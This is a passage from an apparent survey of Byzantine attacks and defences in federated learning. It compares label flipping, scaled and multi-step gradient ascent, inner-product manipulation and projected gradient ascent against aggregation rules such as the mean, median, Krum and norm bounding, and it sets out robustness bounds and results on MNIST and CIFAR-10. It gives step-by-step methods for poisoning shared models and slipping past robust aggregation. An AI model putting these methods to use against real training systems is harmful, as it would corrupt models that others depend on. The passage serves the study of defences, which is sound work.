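| 0 | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 0.4 | 94.4% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 0.6 | 94.3% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 0.8 | 94.3% | 92.8% | 88.3% |
| 1 | 94.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% |

With fairly even data, a worker that flipped all its labels lowered test accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, as the derivation would suggest for δ = 0.1. With very uneven data, accuracy fell by 9.5 points. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so the larger drop is roughly what would happen if the model learned one digit entirely wrongly.

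If one worker held all the examples of a digit, the derivation would put the tipping point at a flipping probability of 0.5, but in the experiment accuracy was still 93.6% at 0.6 and fell sharply only at 0.8. Accuracy may have fallen later than predicted because a real network cannot set every margin independently and Peng and colleagues did not train it to an exact balance.

### The amount of flipped data

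FedAvg gives more weight to workers with more data. Suppose one worker in ten flips its labels and reports nine times as many examples as each of the others. It then has as much weight as the nine honest workers together. In the margin example its share rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the margin falls from 2.2 to 0, and the model can do no better than guess. If it reports ten times as many, the model prefers the false label. The general formula is

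m = ln(honest weight / flipped weight)

where each weight is the share that those workers have in the mean.

*FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) gives all workers the same weight because they can overstate how much data they have. The drawback is that an honest hospital with 100,000 scans then counts no more than one with 1,000.

Dataset size has a second effect, even when all workers have equal weight. A worker that makes a fixed number of passes over more data takes more local steps, so its model can move further from the one it received. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer. As they increased the amount of flipped data, both the length of the update and its loss rose steadily. To get enough data to attack the mean, their attacker pools the data of all the workers it controls, adds copies of the inputs with a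 little random noise, and flips the labels of both the originals and the copies.

In Shejwalkar and colleagues' strongest attacks, each poisoned worker had 20,000 examples on FEMNIST, where an average honest worker had about 20, and 50,000 on CIFAR-10, where the average was about 50. They consider 100 times the average a realistic maximum, since a phone can process only a limited amount of data in one round. When at most 1% of workers were poisoned, even giving them 1,000 times the average amount of data had a negligible effect on accuracy on either dataset. They recommend that servers cap the amount of data each worker may use, which limits both the worker's weight and the number of steps it takes.

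An attacker can also spread the same number of false labels over more workers. Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, give the example of 40% of workers flipping 20% of their labels and 20% of workers flipping 40%. If all workers hold equal amounts of data, 8% of all labels are false in both cases. If the workers also hold similar data and each sends a single gradient, the mean gradient would be the same on average, because each flipped label adds its own fixed-length shift whichever worker holds it.

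Bhatnagar and colleagues tested seven kinds of model on MNIST with 10 and 100 workers, varying the percentage of workers who flipped labels and the percentage of labels they flipped, each from 10% to 100%. For a support vector classifier, which separates classes with a boundary as far from the examples as possible, swapping the two percentages made little difference. Other models were less symmetric, with some keeping more accuracy when a few workers flipped many labels and others when many workers flipped a few. Each worker trained for several passes before reporting, and after many local steps the shifts no longer simply add up. This may explain some of the asymmetry, although two of the seven models were built from decision trees, to which the gradient argument does not apply.

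### Choosing which labels to flip

The attackers considered so far flip labels without regard to their effect on the current gradient. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study an attacker who sees the model and the gradients in every round and picks the most harmful flips within a budget. Let gₖ be the part of the clean gradient that belongs to class k. Changing an example's label from y to c turns the mean gradient against the clean one in proportion to

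gain = g_c · x − g_y · x

For each example it controls, the attacker finds the class with the largest gain. It then flips the labels of the examples with the largest positive gains until it has used up its budget. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for a single step of softmax regression under the mean, but not that it does the most damage over a whole run.

In image-classification experiments, flipping chosen labels lowered accuracy substantially more than flipping the same number at random. Flipping 5% of the labels could be enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. With the same total number of flipped labels, an attacker with access to more of the data could do more damage than one who flipped a larger share of a smaller part, presumably because the first attacker had more examples to choose from.

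In the margin example, by contrast, flipping 5% of the labels only reduces the probability of the true label to 0.95. The difference arises partly because an attacker can concentrate the flips in one class. With ten equally common classes, 5% of all labels is half of one class, which is enough to make a false label as common as the true one in that class. The attacker also chooses which labels to flip again in every round, whereas the margin example assumes that the false labels stay the same.

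### The inverted model as a destination

If the false labels stay the same throughout training, they define an ordinary dataset with its own loss. When every worker sends a single gradient and the server weights each gradient by the amount of data that worker holds, the mean is the gradient of the average loss over all the examples, including those with false labels. This loss is never negative, and for softmax regression it is convex whatever the labels are, so gradient descent with small enough steps does not diverge.

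The flippers therefore pull the model towards a specific classifier. If all workers replaced y with 9 − y, training would produce a model that accurately predicts the inverted labels, so it would reliably classify a 2 as a 7. When only a minority of workers flip labels and all workers hold similar data, the model settles between the correct and inverted labellings, much closer to the correct one. An attacker who relabels only one class as another pulls the model towards a classifier that still gets most answers right.

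Flipped labels can make the parameters converge, in the strict mathematical sense, where clean labels would not. If a model can separate the two classes perfectly, training on clean labels keeps raising the margin, ever more slowly, because a larger margin always lowers the loss a little. With a tenth of the workers flipping labels, the margin stops at 2.2, though the resulting model is worse than the one from clean training.

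Most experiments find that label flipping is a mild attack. Benjamin and colleagues tested seven attacks on three image tasks, with two Byzantine workers out of five, six or seven. Several attacks made training collapse under most aggregation rules, but label flipping had little effect in most cases. The unstable runs of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi are an exception, but they are consistent with the argument, because if the attacker chooses new labels in every round, there is no single mislabelled dataset and so no fixed loss for the server to minimise.

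## What gradient ascent does to the shared model

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on correct labels, whereas label flipping lowers its loss on wrong ones. An attacker can reverse a single gradient step, take many ascent steps, scale up the resulting update, or reverse the honest workers' average instead of its own gradient. Depending on these choices, the attack may slow training slightly or destroy the model.

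### Variants

The main versions of the attack are:

- Sign flipping: worker i computes its honest gradient gᵢ and sends −gᵢ.
- Multi-step ascent: the worker climbs the loss at every local step, then sends the difference between the model it reaches and the one it received.
- Scaled ascent: the worker sends −λgᵢ, with a factor λ greater than 1.
- Inner-product manipulation, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta introduced in *Fall of Empires* (2019): the Byzantine workers all send −λg, where g is the honest mean gradient, and choose λ so that the aggregate points against g.

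The names vary between papers. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) uses "sign flipping" for the first version under FedSGD and the second under FedAvg. Chen and colleagues also list an "update flip", in which the worker reverses its whole local update before sending it. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses "bit flipping" for sending the negative of the honest mean.

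The notation for inner-product manipulation varies too. Xie and colleagues write the vector as −εg, whereas *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses (1 − ζ)g, so ζ = 1.1 there is the same attack as ε = 0.1. λ equals ε in the first notation and ζ − 1 in the second.

### Reversed gradients under the mean

Suppose a fraction δ of the workers send −λg, while the updates of the others average g. The mean is then

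(1 − δ) · g + δ · (−λg) = [1 − δ(1 + λ)] · g

The server still moves the model along the line of the honest gradient, but the attack multiplies each step by 1 − δ(1 + λ). The table gives this multiplier when a tenth of the workers are Byzantine.

| λ | Multiplier for δ = 0.1 | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Improves more slowly |
| 5 | 0.4 | Improves much more slowly |
| 9 | 0 | Stalls |
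| 20 | −1.1 | Climbs the loss, in steps 10% longer than the honest ones |

The multiplier reaches zero at λ = (1 − δ)/δ. Without scaling (λ = 1), it is 1 − 2δ, which stays positive as long as fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. A minority of sign flippers therefore cannot reverse the average step, and for δ = 0.1 the server could restore the original step by raising its step size by a quarter. With scaling, a small δ gives little protection because the attacker can send a longer vector. One Byzantine worker in a hundred can reverse the step with a λ above 99, and one in a thousand with a λ above 999.

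The calculation treats g as known exactly. If each attacker instead scales its own gradient, it also scales the sampling noise in that gradient. For independent gradients with noise variance σ², the noise in the mean has variance (1 − δ + δλ²)σ²/n. At δ = 0.1 and λ = 9, this is nine times the usual σ²/n, so the model moves at random instead of standing still.

Li and colleagues ran attacks that can be used to check the multiplier. Five of their 20 workers were Byzantine, all workers held similar MNIST data, and each sent a single gradient. Without an attack, the model trained on the mean gradient reached 97.1% accuracy. With λ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.625, and accuracy was 96.2%. Sign flipping has a multiplier of 0.5, and accuracy was 95.2%. With λ = 100, the multiplier is −24.25, and the model did no better than guessing.

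The fit is worse on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.2% with λ = 0.5 but to 57.6% with sign flipping, although the two multipliers are close. Noise may explain part of the gap. The attackers with λ = 0.5 sent a multiple of the honest mean, which shrank the noise in the aggregate along with the gradient. The sign flippers sent their own noisy gradients, which halved the gradient but left the noise as large as before.

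Heterogeneity also weakens the calculation. If the Byzantine workers hold different data, the server in effect minimises

(1 − δ) · (honest workers' loss) − δλ · (loss on the Byzantine workers' data)

and the two parts no longer share a gradient. If only Byzantine workers have pictures of kangaroos, no honest worker's kangaroo pictures oppose them, and even unscaled ascent can keep making the model worse at kangaroos. With very uneven MNIST data, sign flipping lowered Li and colleagues' accuracy to 18.2%.

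### Several local steps

Multi-step ascent can produce a large λ even if the attacker doesn't deliberately scale its update. For example, a model with one parameter w and loss w²/2 has gradient w. Suppose every worker starts at w = 1 and takes 50 local steps with a step size of 0.1. An honest worker multiplies w by 0.9 at each step and ends at 0.005, so its update is about −1, while a worker using gradient ascent multiplies w by 1.1 at each step and ends at 117, so its update is about +116.

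The honest worker's gradient shrinks as it approaches the minimum, while the ascender's grows as it moves away. With one ascender among ten workers, the average update is +10.7 and the model moves far uphill. If the attacker had instead trained honestly and reversed only the finished update, it would have sent about +1 and the average would have been −0.8, as in the single-step case with λ = 1.

In Li and colleagues' tests on MNIST with similar data, sign flipping with one gradient per round left accuracy under mean aggregation at 95.2%. Reversing each of 50 local steps lowered it to 11.35%, the score of a model that labels every test image a 1. How quickly the ascender's update grows depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy and a linear classifier, the gradient has a maximum length, so the update grows more slowly than in the example.

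### Why no linear rule can resist

Scaled ascent moves the mean along a single line, but one Byzantine worker can in fact move it to any vector U. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for all rules of the form

F = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ

with fixed weights aᵢ, none of them zero. If the Byzantine worker is the last one, it sends

gₙ = (U − a₁g₁ − … − aₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / aₙ

When the server multiplies this by aₙ, it gets U minus the other workers' contributions. It then adds those contributions, which leaves only U. The proof requires only that aₙ is non-zero. To set aₙ to zero, the server would have to know which worker is Byzantine. The proof does not apply to the median, Krum or norm bounding because they treat an update differently depending on its value.

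The attacker has exact control only if it knows the weights and every other update of the current round before it sends its own. Blanchard and colleagues assume it has this knowledge. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical, because an attacker that waits for the honest updates cannot finish before the slowest honest worker and may miss the server's deadline.

An attacker who can estimate the sum of the honest updates can approximately control the mean. Suppose four honest workers send updates that add up to 4.4, and a fifth worker wants the mean to be −1 but believes the sum is 4.0. It sends 5 · (−1) − 4.0 = −9, and the mean is −0.92. This misses the target by 0.08, a fifth of the error in the estimated sum.

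Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attack on servers that average the workers' updates. The attacker uses gradient ascent to compute an update that increases the loss, then multiplies it by a huge constant such as 10²⁰. The attacker doesn't need to know what the other workers send. If the server selects this worker once, the update is enough to ruin the model completely.

### Ascent compared with label flipping

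Both attacks lower the two-class margin m, used above for label flipping, so we can compare the force each applies to it. A label-flipping worker lowers m with a force of σ(m), the probability of the true label. A worker using unscaled gradient ascent lowers it with a force of σ(−m), the same force with which an honest worker raises it. The last three columns of the table give the net force when a tenth of the workers attack.

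| Margin m | Flipper's force downwards | Ascender's force downwards | Net, flipping | Net, ascent with λ = 1 | Net, ascent with λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.08 | −0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.55 |
| −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.80 | +0.72 | −0.99 |

At a margin of 2.2, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a flipper's gradient is nine times as large as an ascender's. At −2.2, that probability is 0.1, and the ascender's gradient is nine times as large as the flipper's. Flipping weakens as it succeeds because a model that already predicts the false label has little left to learn from it, while ascent strengthens because the gradient of the loss on correct labels is largest where the model is most wrong.

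The honest workers' force grows in the same proportion as the attackers', so the net force under ascent is [1 − δ(1 + λ)] · σ(−m), which has the same sign at every margin. The margin keeps rising if λ is below the threshold, though more slowly than it would without an attack, and keeps falling if λ is above it. If a tenth of the workers flip labels instead, they hold the margin at 2.2, so after very long training they would leave this model less confident than if the same fraction had used unscaled gradient ascent.

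Above the threshold, gradient ascent can keep raising the loss indefinitely, because cross-entropy has a lower limit of zero but no upper limit. When the margin m is far below zero, the loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is close to −m, so it rises by about one for every unit the margin falls. A squared-error loss grows faster. For the loss w²/2, a multiplier of −1.1 and a step size of 0.1 make w grow by 11% per round, or about 185-fold in 50 rounds.

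With more than two classes, a label flipper also chooses which wrong answer the model learns, whereas a gradient ascender does not. In softmax regression, an ascent step lowers the score of the true class and raises the score of each wrong class in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely wrong class gains the most. If the model tends to mistake 4s for 9s, ascent on pictures of 4s mainly strengthens that confusion.

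### Inner-product manipulation

A server can easily recognise a vector multiplied by 10²⁰, and robust aggregation rules discard it. Xie and colleagues looked for reversed vectors that these rules would accept. They observed that proofs of robustness often limit the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean gradient g, while progress depends on the aggregate's direction. Near a minimum, g is short, so an aggregate can lie within the permitted distance and still have a negative inner product with g. A small descent step using that aggregate raises the loss.

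To attack the coordinate-wise median, Byzantine workers send values beyond all the honest ones, in the direction opposite to the sign of the honest mean. In Xie and colleagues' example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, which came from an honest worker but sends the model uphill because its sign is opposite to that of the honest mean.

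They prove that such an attack works on average if n = 2f + 1 and every coordinate of g is smaller in absolute value than σ/√(n − f − 1), where σ is the smallest standard deviation of an honest gradient in any coordinate. With 13 honest and 12 Byzantine workers, the limit is 0.29σ. As training proceeds, g shrinks but sampling noise remains, so training eventually meets this condition.

Krum rejects distant vectors, so attackers must send small ones instead. In an example from Xie and colleagues, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. Krum's score for each value is the sum of four squared distances. Because the Byzantine values are identical, two of their four distances are zero, and each scores 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0, so Krum returns −0.1.

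The conditions in the theorem for Krum are sufficient for the attack to succeed, but not necessary. The theorem assumes n = 2f + 3, bounds on the distances between honest gradients, and more than 2(λ + 2)²/λ² + 2 honest workers, which is more than 52 for λ = 0.5 and more than 884 for λ = 0.1. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, Krum failed at both values of λ with only 14 honest workers and 11 Byzantine ones, but it withstood λ = 10.

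A vector that is dangerous under one aggregation rule can be nearly harmless under another. With 11 of 25 workers Byzantine and λ = 0.1, the multiplier for the plain mean is 0.52, so the model still learns at about half speed. With λ = 10, the multiplier is −3.84 and the mean fails, but Krum discards the attackers' vectors.

Xie and colleagues also explain why earlier tests had not revealed the problem. Yin and colleagues tested the median with flipped labels, which probably produce values on both sides of the honest ones that partly cancel. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum with a very long reversed gradient, which Krum rejects. Xie and colleagues do not claim that the earlier proofs were wrong. Krum's guarantee, for example, requires g to be long compared with the noise, which stops being true as training converges.

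Later attackers search for the best λ. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, the attackers try a range of values in every round and keep the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest mean. The search measures only distance, so the value it finds may not be the one that turns the aggregate most strongly against g.

### Ascent with a limited length

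Norm bounding takes λ out of the attacker's hands, because −20g and −10²⁰g have the same effect once both exceed the limit τ. Benjamin and colleagues point out that clipping ignores direction, and the shortened update still points uphill. If the honest updates are all within the limit, the mean becomes

[1 − δ(1 + τ/‖g‖)] · g

This is the earlier multiplier with τ/‖g‖ in place of λ. If the honest mean gradient g is as long as the limit τ, the result is the same as for λ = 1, and the multiplier is 0.8 when δ = 0.1. But honest updates partly cancel when the server averages them, so g is usually shorter than a typical update. With the same δ, the multiplier falls to 0.4 if ‖g‖ is a fifth of τ, and to zero if it is a ninth of τ.

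Projected gradient ascent, from Shejwalkar and colleagues, uses as much length as the server allows. The attacker proceeds in four steps:

1. It computes honest updates on the data of the workers it controls and takes their average length.
2. Starting from the current shared model, it climbs the loss on correct data for several steps.
3. It rescales the resulting update to the average length from the first step.
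4. It simulates the server's aggregation rule with different multiples of this update and sends the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest mean.

The simulation in the last step matters for rules that discard outliers, such as Multi-Krum, because the attacker needs a multiple large enough to have an effect but small enough that the rule keeps the update. Norm bounding requires no search, because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows τ and can send an update of exactly that length, so ascent determines only the update's direction.

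With a cap of τ, the model stops improving when the honest mean gradient has shrunk to a length of δτ/(1 − δ), because the honest and malicious contributions then cancel. In the margin example with δ = 0.1 and a cap of 0.3, it stops when the true label's probability is about 0.97, the same point as with capped label flippers. Both attacks push the margin down, so their vectors are indistinguishable once they reach the maximum length. The ascender has to enlarge its own gradient about ninefold to reach that length.

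How far the model's parameters end up from their best values depends on the curvature of the loss. Let x be the distance from the minimum in one direction, and let the honest loss be hx²/2, so that the honest gradient is hx. Attackers who always push outwards with length τ hold the model at

x = δτ / ((1 − δ)h)

For δ = 0.1 and τ = 1, this is 0.11 if h = 1 but 11 if h = 0.01. Along a nearly flat direction, the honest workers' updates barely counteract the attack, so small malicious updates can add up over many rounds to a distance much greater than any single update. The resulting excess loss is proportional to 1/h.

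Karimireddy and colleagues proved a related limit for every method that does not use the record of which worker sent which update in earlier rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For some strongly convex problems, the expected excess loss stays at least on the order of δσ²/μ however long training lasts, where σ² bounds the noise variance of a gradient and μ is the smallest curvature. The attackers add a bias small enough that the server cannot distinguish it from noise in any single round.

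Such pushes accumulate only if their direction persists. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that many attacks largely cancel themselves out because their direction changes from round to round. Their own attack keeps one random direction for the whole run. Gradient ascent can have the same weakness near a minimum, where a worker's gradient is mostly noise and gives a different uphill direction each time. This may be one reason slow poisoning did limited damage in a 5,000-round test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, where accuracy under norm bounding fell by less than 5% with 0.1% of the workers compromised.

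To counter persistent small pushes, honest workers can use momentum, sending a running average of their recent gradients. Averaging removes much of the noise but leaves a constant bias intact, so the attack is harder to hide. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the honest workers' averages draw closer together during training, which tightens the limit that a robust rule places on the attackers' influence. However, *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents a redesigned attack that gets round centred clipping with momentum by exploiting the momentum vector that the server broadcasts to the workers.

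## Proofs comparing corrupted data with arbitrary updates

A worker that can send arbitrary updates has more freedom than one that only trains on corrupted data, but theoretical papers differ on whether it can do more damage. Two find that the worst case is essentially the same for both attacks. A third finds that taking the ordinary mean of the updates can be the best defence if workers corrupt only labels, and a fourth finds that arbitrary updates can do more harm to a model's performance on new data.

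### What a robust rule guarantees

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a precise definition of robustness. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

where x̄ is the mean of the vectors in S. If S is the honest group, the rule's squared error is at most κ times the spread of the honest updates. The condition has to hold for every group of n − f workers because the server does not know which group is honest.

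In the earlier example, four honest workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.1 and a spread of 0.065. When the fifth worker sends −20, the median returns 1.0, with a squared error of 0.01, or 0.15 times the spread. The mean returns −3.12, with a squared error 274 times the spread. A more extreme fifth value can increase this ratio without limit, so no value of κ is large enough for the mean.

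No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If the honest workers are those who sent 0, the honest spread is zero and the rule must return 0. But the honest group could instead consist of the f workers who sent 1 and n − 2f of those who sent 0. The mean of that group is f/(n − f), so returning 0 gives a squared error of f/(n − 2f) times the group's spread.

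The table shows the κ that Allouah and colleagues derived for three rules, with r = f/(n − 2f) and 100 workers. The values omit constant factors, so they show how each κ grows with f but can't be used to rank the rules.

| Rule | κ | f = 1 | f = 10 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 6 |
| Krum | 1 + r | 1.01 | 1.13 | 3 |
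| Median | (1 + r)² | 1.02 | 1.27 | 9 |

When few workers are Byzantine, κ is close to zero for the trimmed mean but stays near 1 for Krum and the median, because both can differ from the mean of the honest workers' updates even without an attack.

Allouah and colleagues improve the worst-case performance of such rules with a preliminary step called nearest neighbour mixing. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the rule. In the example with −20, every honest update becomes 1.1, so the median returns exactly the honest mean. If the fifth worker sends 0.6 instead, mixing increases the error, because the median is 0.875 with mixing and 1.0 without it.

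A robust rule also limits the error of a whole training run. Suppose the spread of the honest gradients is at most G² at every w. Allouah and colleagues prove that T rounds of gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule then find a model where the squared length of the honest mean gradient is at most 4κG², which longer training does not reduce, plus a term proportional to 1/T.

### Why half the workers is the limit

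Suppose five of ten workers send 0, the other five send 1, and f = 5. Because either group could be the honest one and neither has any spread, the definition requires the rule to return both exactly 0 and exactly 1, which is impossible for any κ. Peng and colleagues use this argument for their own, similar definition of robustness. More rounds or more data do not help, because the two groups can keep sending the same values.

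Heterogeneity can lower the limit further. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a fixed bound G² on the spread does not exist even for some simple tasks. If one worker's loss is w²/2 and another's is constant, their gradients are w and 0, and the spread is w²/4, which grows without limit. They therefore allow a spread of up to G² + B²‖g‖², where g is the honest mean gradient, and prove that no method can guarantee any accuracy unless

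f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

This limit is the usual one half when B = 0, one third when B = 1, and one eleventh when B = 3.

The proof uses three groups of workers. The first f workers have a steep loss with its minimum at some point z, another f have an equally steep loss with its minimum at 0, and the other n − 2f have a nearly flat loss, also with its minimum at 0. If the first group is honest and the second is Byzantine, the best model is close to z, because the flat losses barely shift the minimum. If the first group is Byzantine and the others are honest, the best model is 0. The server receives the same losses in both cases, and z can be arbitrarily far from 0 if B is large enough.

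### Turning a gradient attack into a dataset

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies personalised federated learning, in which each worker i has its own model θᵢ and all workers share a model w. Training minimises the sum of the workers' losses plus a penalty λ‖w − θᵢ‖² for each worker, which keeps the individual models close to the shared one. Each worker fits θᵢ to its own data and sends the gradient of its penalty, 2λ(w − θᵢ).

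Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that an attacker who can send any vectors has no advantage in this system over one who can only corrupt data. If the first attacker can bring the shared model to a chosen target, then some dataset can bring it arbitrarily close to that target, and the converse also holds. The theorem assumes convex losses, a constant step size and an attack whose vectors converge. It also assumes local PAC* learning, which means that a worker with enough data consistent with some model will learn that model as its θᵢ, whatever the other workers do.

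The proof turns the attack into a dataset in two steps:

1. Suppose the shared model settles at the target w* while the attacker's vectors settle at g*. A worker whose own model stays fixed at θ = w* − g*/(2λ) would also send g* at that point, so the attacker can replace its changing vectors with one fixed model.
2. The attacker collects many inputs and labels them with the answers that θ gives. By the local PAC* property, ordinary training on these data then produces a model close to θ.

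For example, suppose four honest workers have so much data that their own models stay at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. The shared model settles at the average of all five workers' models. To move it to 3, the fifth worker needs a model of 10.6, which it can get by labelling its data with that model's predictions. The limit on the gradient of a flipped label does not prevent this, because the worker sends the distance between the shared model and its own model, and its own model can take any value.

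Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with ten honest workers, each with 6,000 images, and one attacker. The attacker wanted a model that classifies every digit as the next one, and 9 as 0. It first used what they call a counter-gradient attack. In each round, the attacker works out the sum of the other workers' previous updates from how the shared model moved. It assumes they will send the same updates again, and sends the vector that would then move the model to the target.

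This attack succeeded, and Farhadkhani and colleagues converted it into a dataset of 2,000 images that had the same effect, equal to 3.3% of the honest workers' 60,000. They generated images close to the boundaries between classes, where each label gives the most information about the model, instead of using ordinary digits. Some pixel values lay outside the valid range. A version with valid pixels also worked but needed many more images. In linear regression, a single data point is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of workers and its label in proportion to the square of that number. A simple outlier check could therefore catch it.

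The counter-gradient attack failed when the penalty was λ‖w − θᵢ‖, without the square. The gradient of this penalty has norm at most λ, so a worker with an extreme model pulls w no harder than one with a moderately different model. The equivalence still holds for this penalty, but both kinds of attacker are weak.

Even so, no method can remove the attacker's influence completely. A corollary shows that when f of the n workers are poisoned, no method can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the average of the honest workers' preferred models stays below f/(n − f) times the largest distance between any two of those preferred models. If a tenth of the workers are poisoned, that factor is one ninth.

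Linear and logistic regression have the local PAC* property, but deep neural networks generally do not. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters without changing its outputs, so no dataset can determine a unique set of parameters. The theory can still apply to the last layer of a network if the other layers are fixed. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) notes that proofs of the equivalence cover only convex settings, and asks whether data poisoning can match gradient attacks in non-convex ones. Boudou and colleagues add that the 2022 proof does not apply to training with a robust aggregation rule.

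### The same order of error under both threats

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, consider ordinary training of one shared model. They ask whether a defence against arbitrary updates is excessive if the real danger is bad data. Their measure is the excess loss, which is the difference between the honest workers' average loss at the final model and its lowest possible value. Under both threats, they find that the best achievable guarantee is of order

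(f/n) · ζ²/μ

Here ζ² bounds the spread of the honest gradients, as G² does above. The constant μ comes from the assumption that the squared length of the honest mean gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss, which holds for strongly convex losses and some non-convex ones. The other assumptions are that the gradients change smoothly and that their sampling noise has bounded variance.

The lower bound can be proved using only corrupted data. Suppose each of ten workers has the loss (w − x)²/2 for its own number x, and at most one worker is poisoned. Nine workers hold x = 0 and one holds x = 3. If the 3 is false, the best model is w = 0. If the 3 is genuine and one of the zeros is false, the best model is the average of eight zeros and a 3, or 0.33. The server cannot tell which case is true, so any model it chooses will differ from one of these answers by at least 0.17, an excess loss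 of about 0.014. Every worker follows the protocol in both cases, so even a method designed only for corrupted data cannot avoid this error.

For the upper bound, Farhadkhani and colleagues allow arbitrary updates. The honest workers send momentum, and the server takes the trimmed mean. After long training, the excess loss is at most

(9/2) · c · ζ²/μ, where c = (6f/(n − 2f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

If f/n stays below a constant smaller than one half, this grows at the same rate as the lower bound. They conclude that a defence against arbitrary updates is also optimal against corrupted data.

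However, "the same order" leaves out constant factors, which are large here. With one Byzantine worker in ten, c is 0.84. In the example with nine zeros and a 3, ζ² is 0.89 and μ is 1, so the upper bound is 3.4, about 240 times the unavoidable error of 0.014. The proofs therefore do not rule out that arbitrary updates could do considerably more damage than corrupted data in a given system. The number of rounds needed also matches only up to a factor of L/μ, where L limits how fast the gradients change. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that no method can avoid this factor.

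They also compare two ways of distributing corrupted data. If f workers have only corrupted data and every other worker has b corrupted examples out of m, the best achievable excess loss is of order

(f/n) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ

where σ² bounds the variance of the gradients within one worker's data. Corrupting all the data of 10% of workers is therefore worse than corrupting 10% of every worker's data if the differences between workers are larger than those within a worker's own data. To achieve this error, each worker also has to use a robust rule when it combines the gradients of its own examples.

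### False labels and the mean

Peng and colleagues restrict the attacker further, to changing labels, and assume that each poisoned worker's gradient stays within a distance A of the honest mean gradient. If a fraction δ of the workers is poisoned, the mean of all the updates differs from the honest mean by δ times the distance between the poisoned and honest mean gradients. That distance is at most A, so the error in any round is at most δA, apart from sampling noise. Over a long run, the average squared length of the honest mean gradient is of order δ²A². This guarantee holds for any δ below 1, even if most workers are poisoned, but the bound is weak when δA is large.

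For a robust rule, the corresponding error is of order ρ²ξ². Here ξ is the largest distance between one honest worker's gradient and the honest mean, and ρ is the rule's largest possible error as a multiple of that distance. Peng and colleagues prove that no rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ), or below 1 if that is smaller. They also prove a lower bound for every method that treats workers alike regardless of who they are. For such a method, the error can be at least of order

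δ² · min(A², ξ²)

When A is no larger than about ξ, the mean reaches this limit, so no other method can beat it by more than a constant factor.

The two upper bounds have the same constant factor, so the mean has the better guarantee when δA is less than ρξ. With one poisoned worker in ten, δ is 0.1 and the smallest possible ρ is 0.125, so the mean's guarantee is better than even an ideal rule's when A is below 1.25ξ. For the trimmed mean with nine honest workers, Peng and colleagues can prove only that ρ is at most 1.125, so the mean's guarantee is better for any A up to about 11ξ. The trimmed mean may do better in practice than its guarantee.

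In the example with nine zeros and a 3, the mean is 0.3 and the median is 0. The mean misses the right answer by 0.3 if the 3 is false, and the median may miss it by 0.33 if the 3 is genuine, so the two rules are about equally good in the worst case. But if the poisoned worker could send 300 while honest values never differed by more than 3, the mean could be off by 30, while the median would still be off by no more than 0.33.

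The size of ξ depends on how workers' data differ. If all honest workers hold similar data, ξ is close to zero but A is not, so a robust rule has the advantage. Peng and colleagues prove for softmax regression that A is at most of the same order as ξ when each class belongs to only one worker. They also measured the two distances on neural networks and found them to be close in this case.

They tested the prediction on a softmax classifier and the small network, both trained on MNIST, and on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, again with one poisoned worker in ten. With evenly divided data, the mean was clearly the worst rule for the softmax classifier, while nearly all rules did well for the networks. When they gave each worker a single class, the mean was the best rule for all three models, though every rule under attack did worse than the mean did without one. When they poisoned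 two or three of the ten workers, the mean generally remained the best rule for the networks.

The next table adds results for four robust rules to the earlier results for the mean on the small network. It gives test accuracy in per cent when none or all of the poisoned worker's labels are flipped. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average. LFighter groups similar gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser cluster as probably poisoned.

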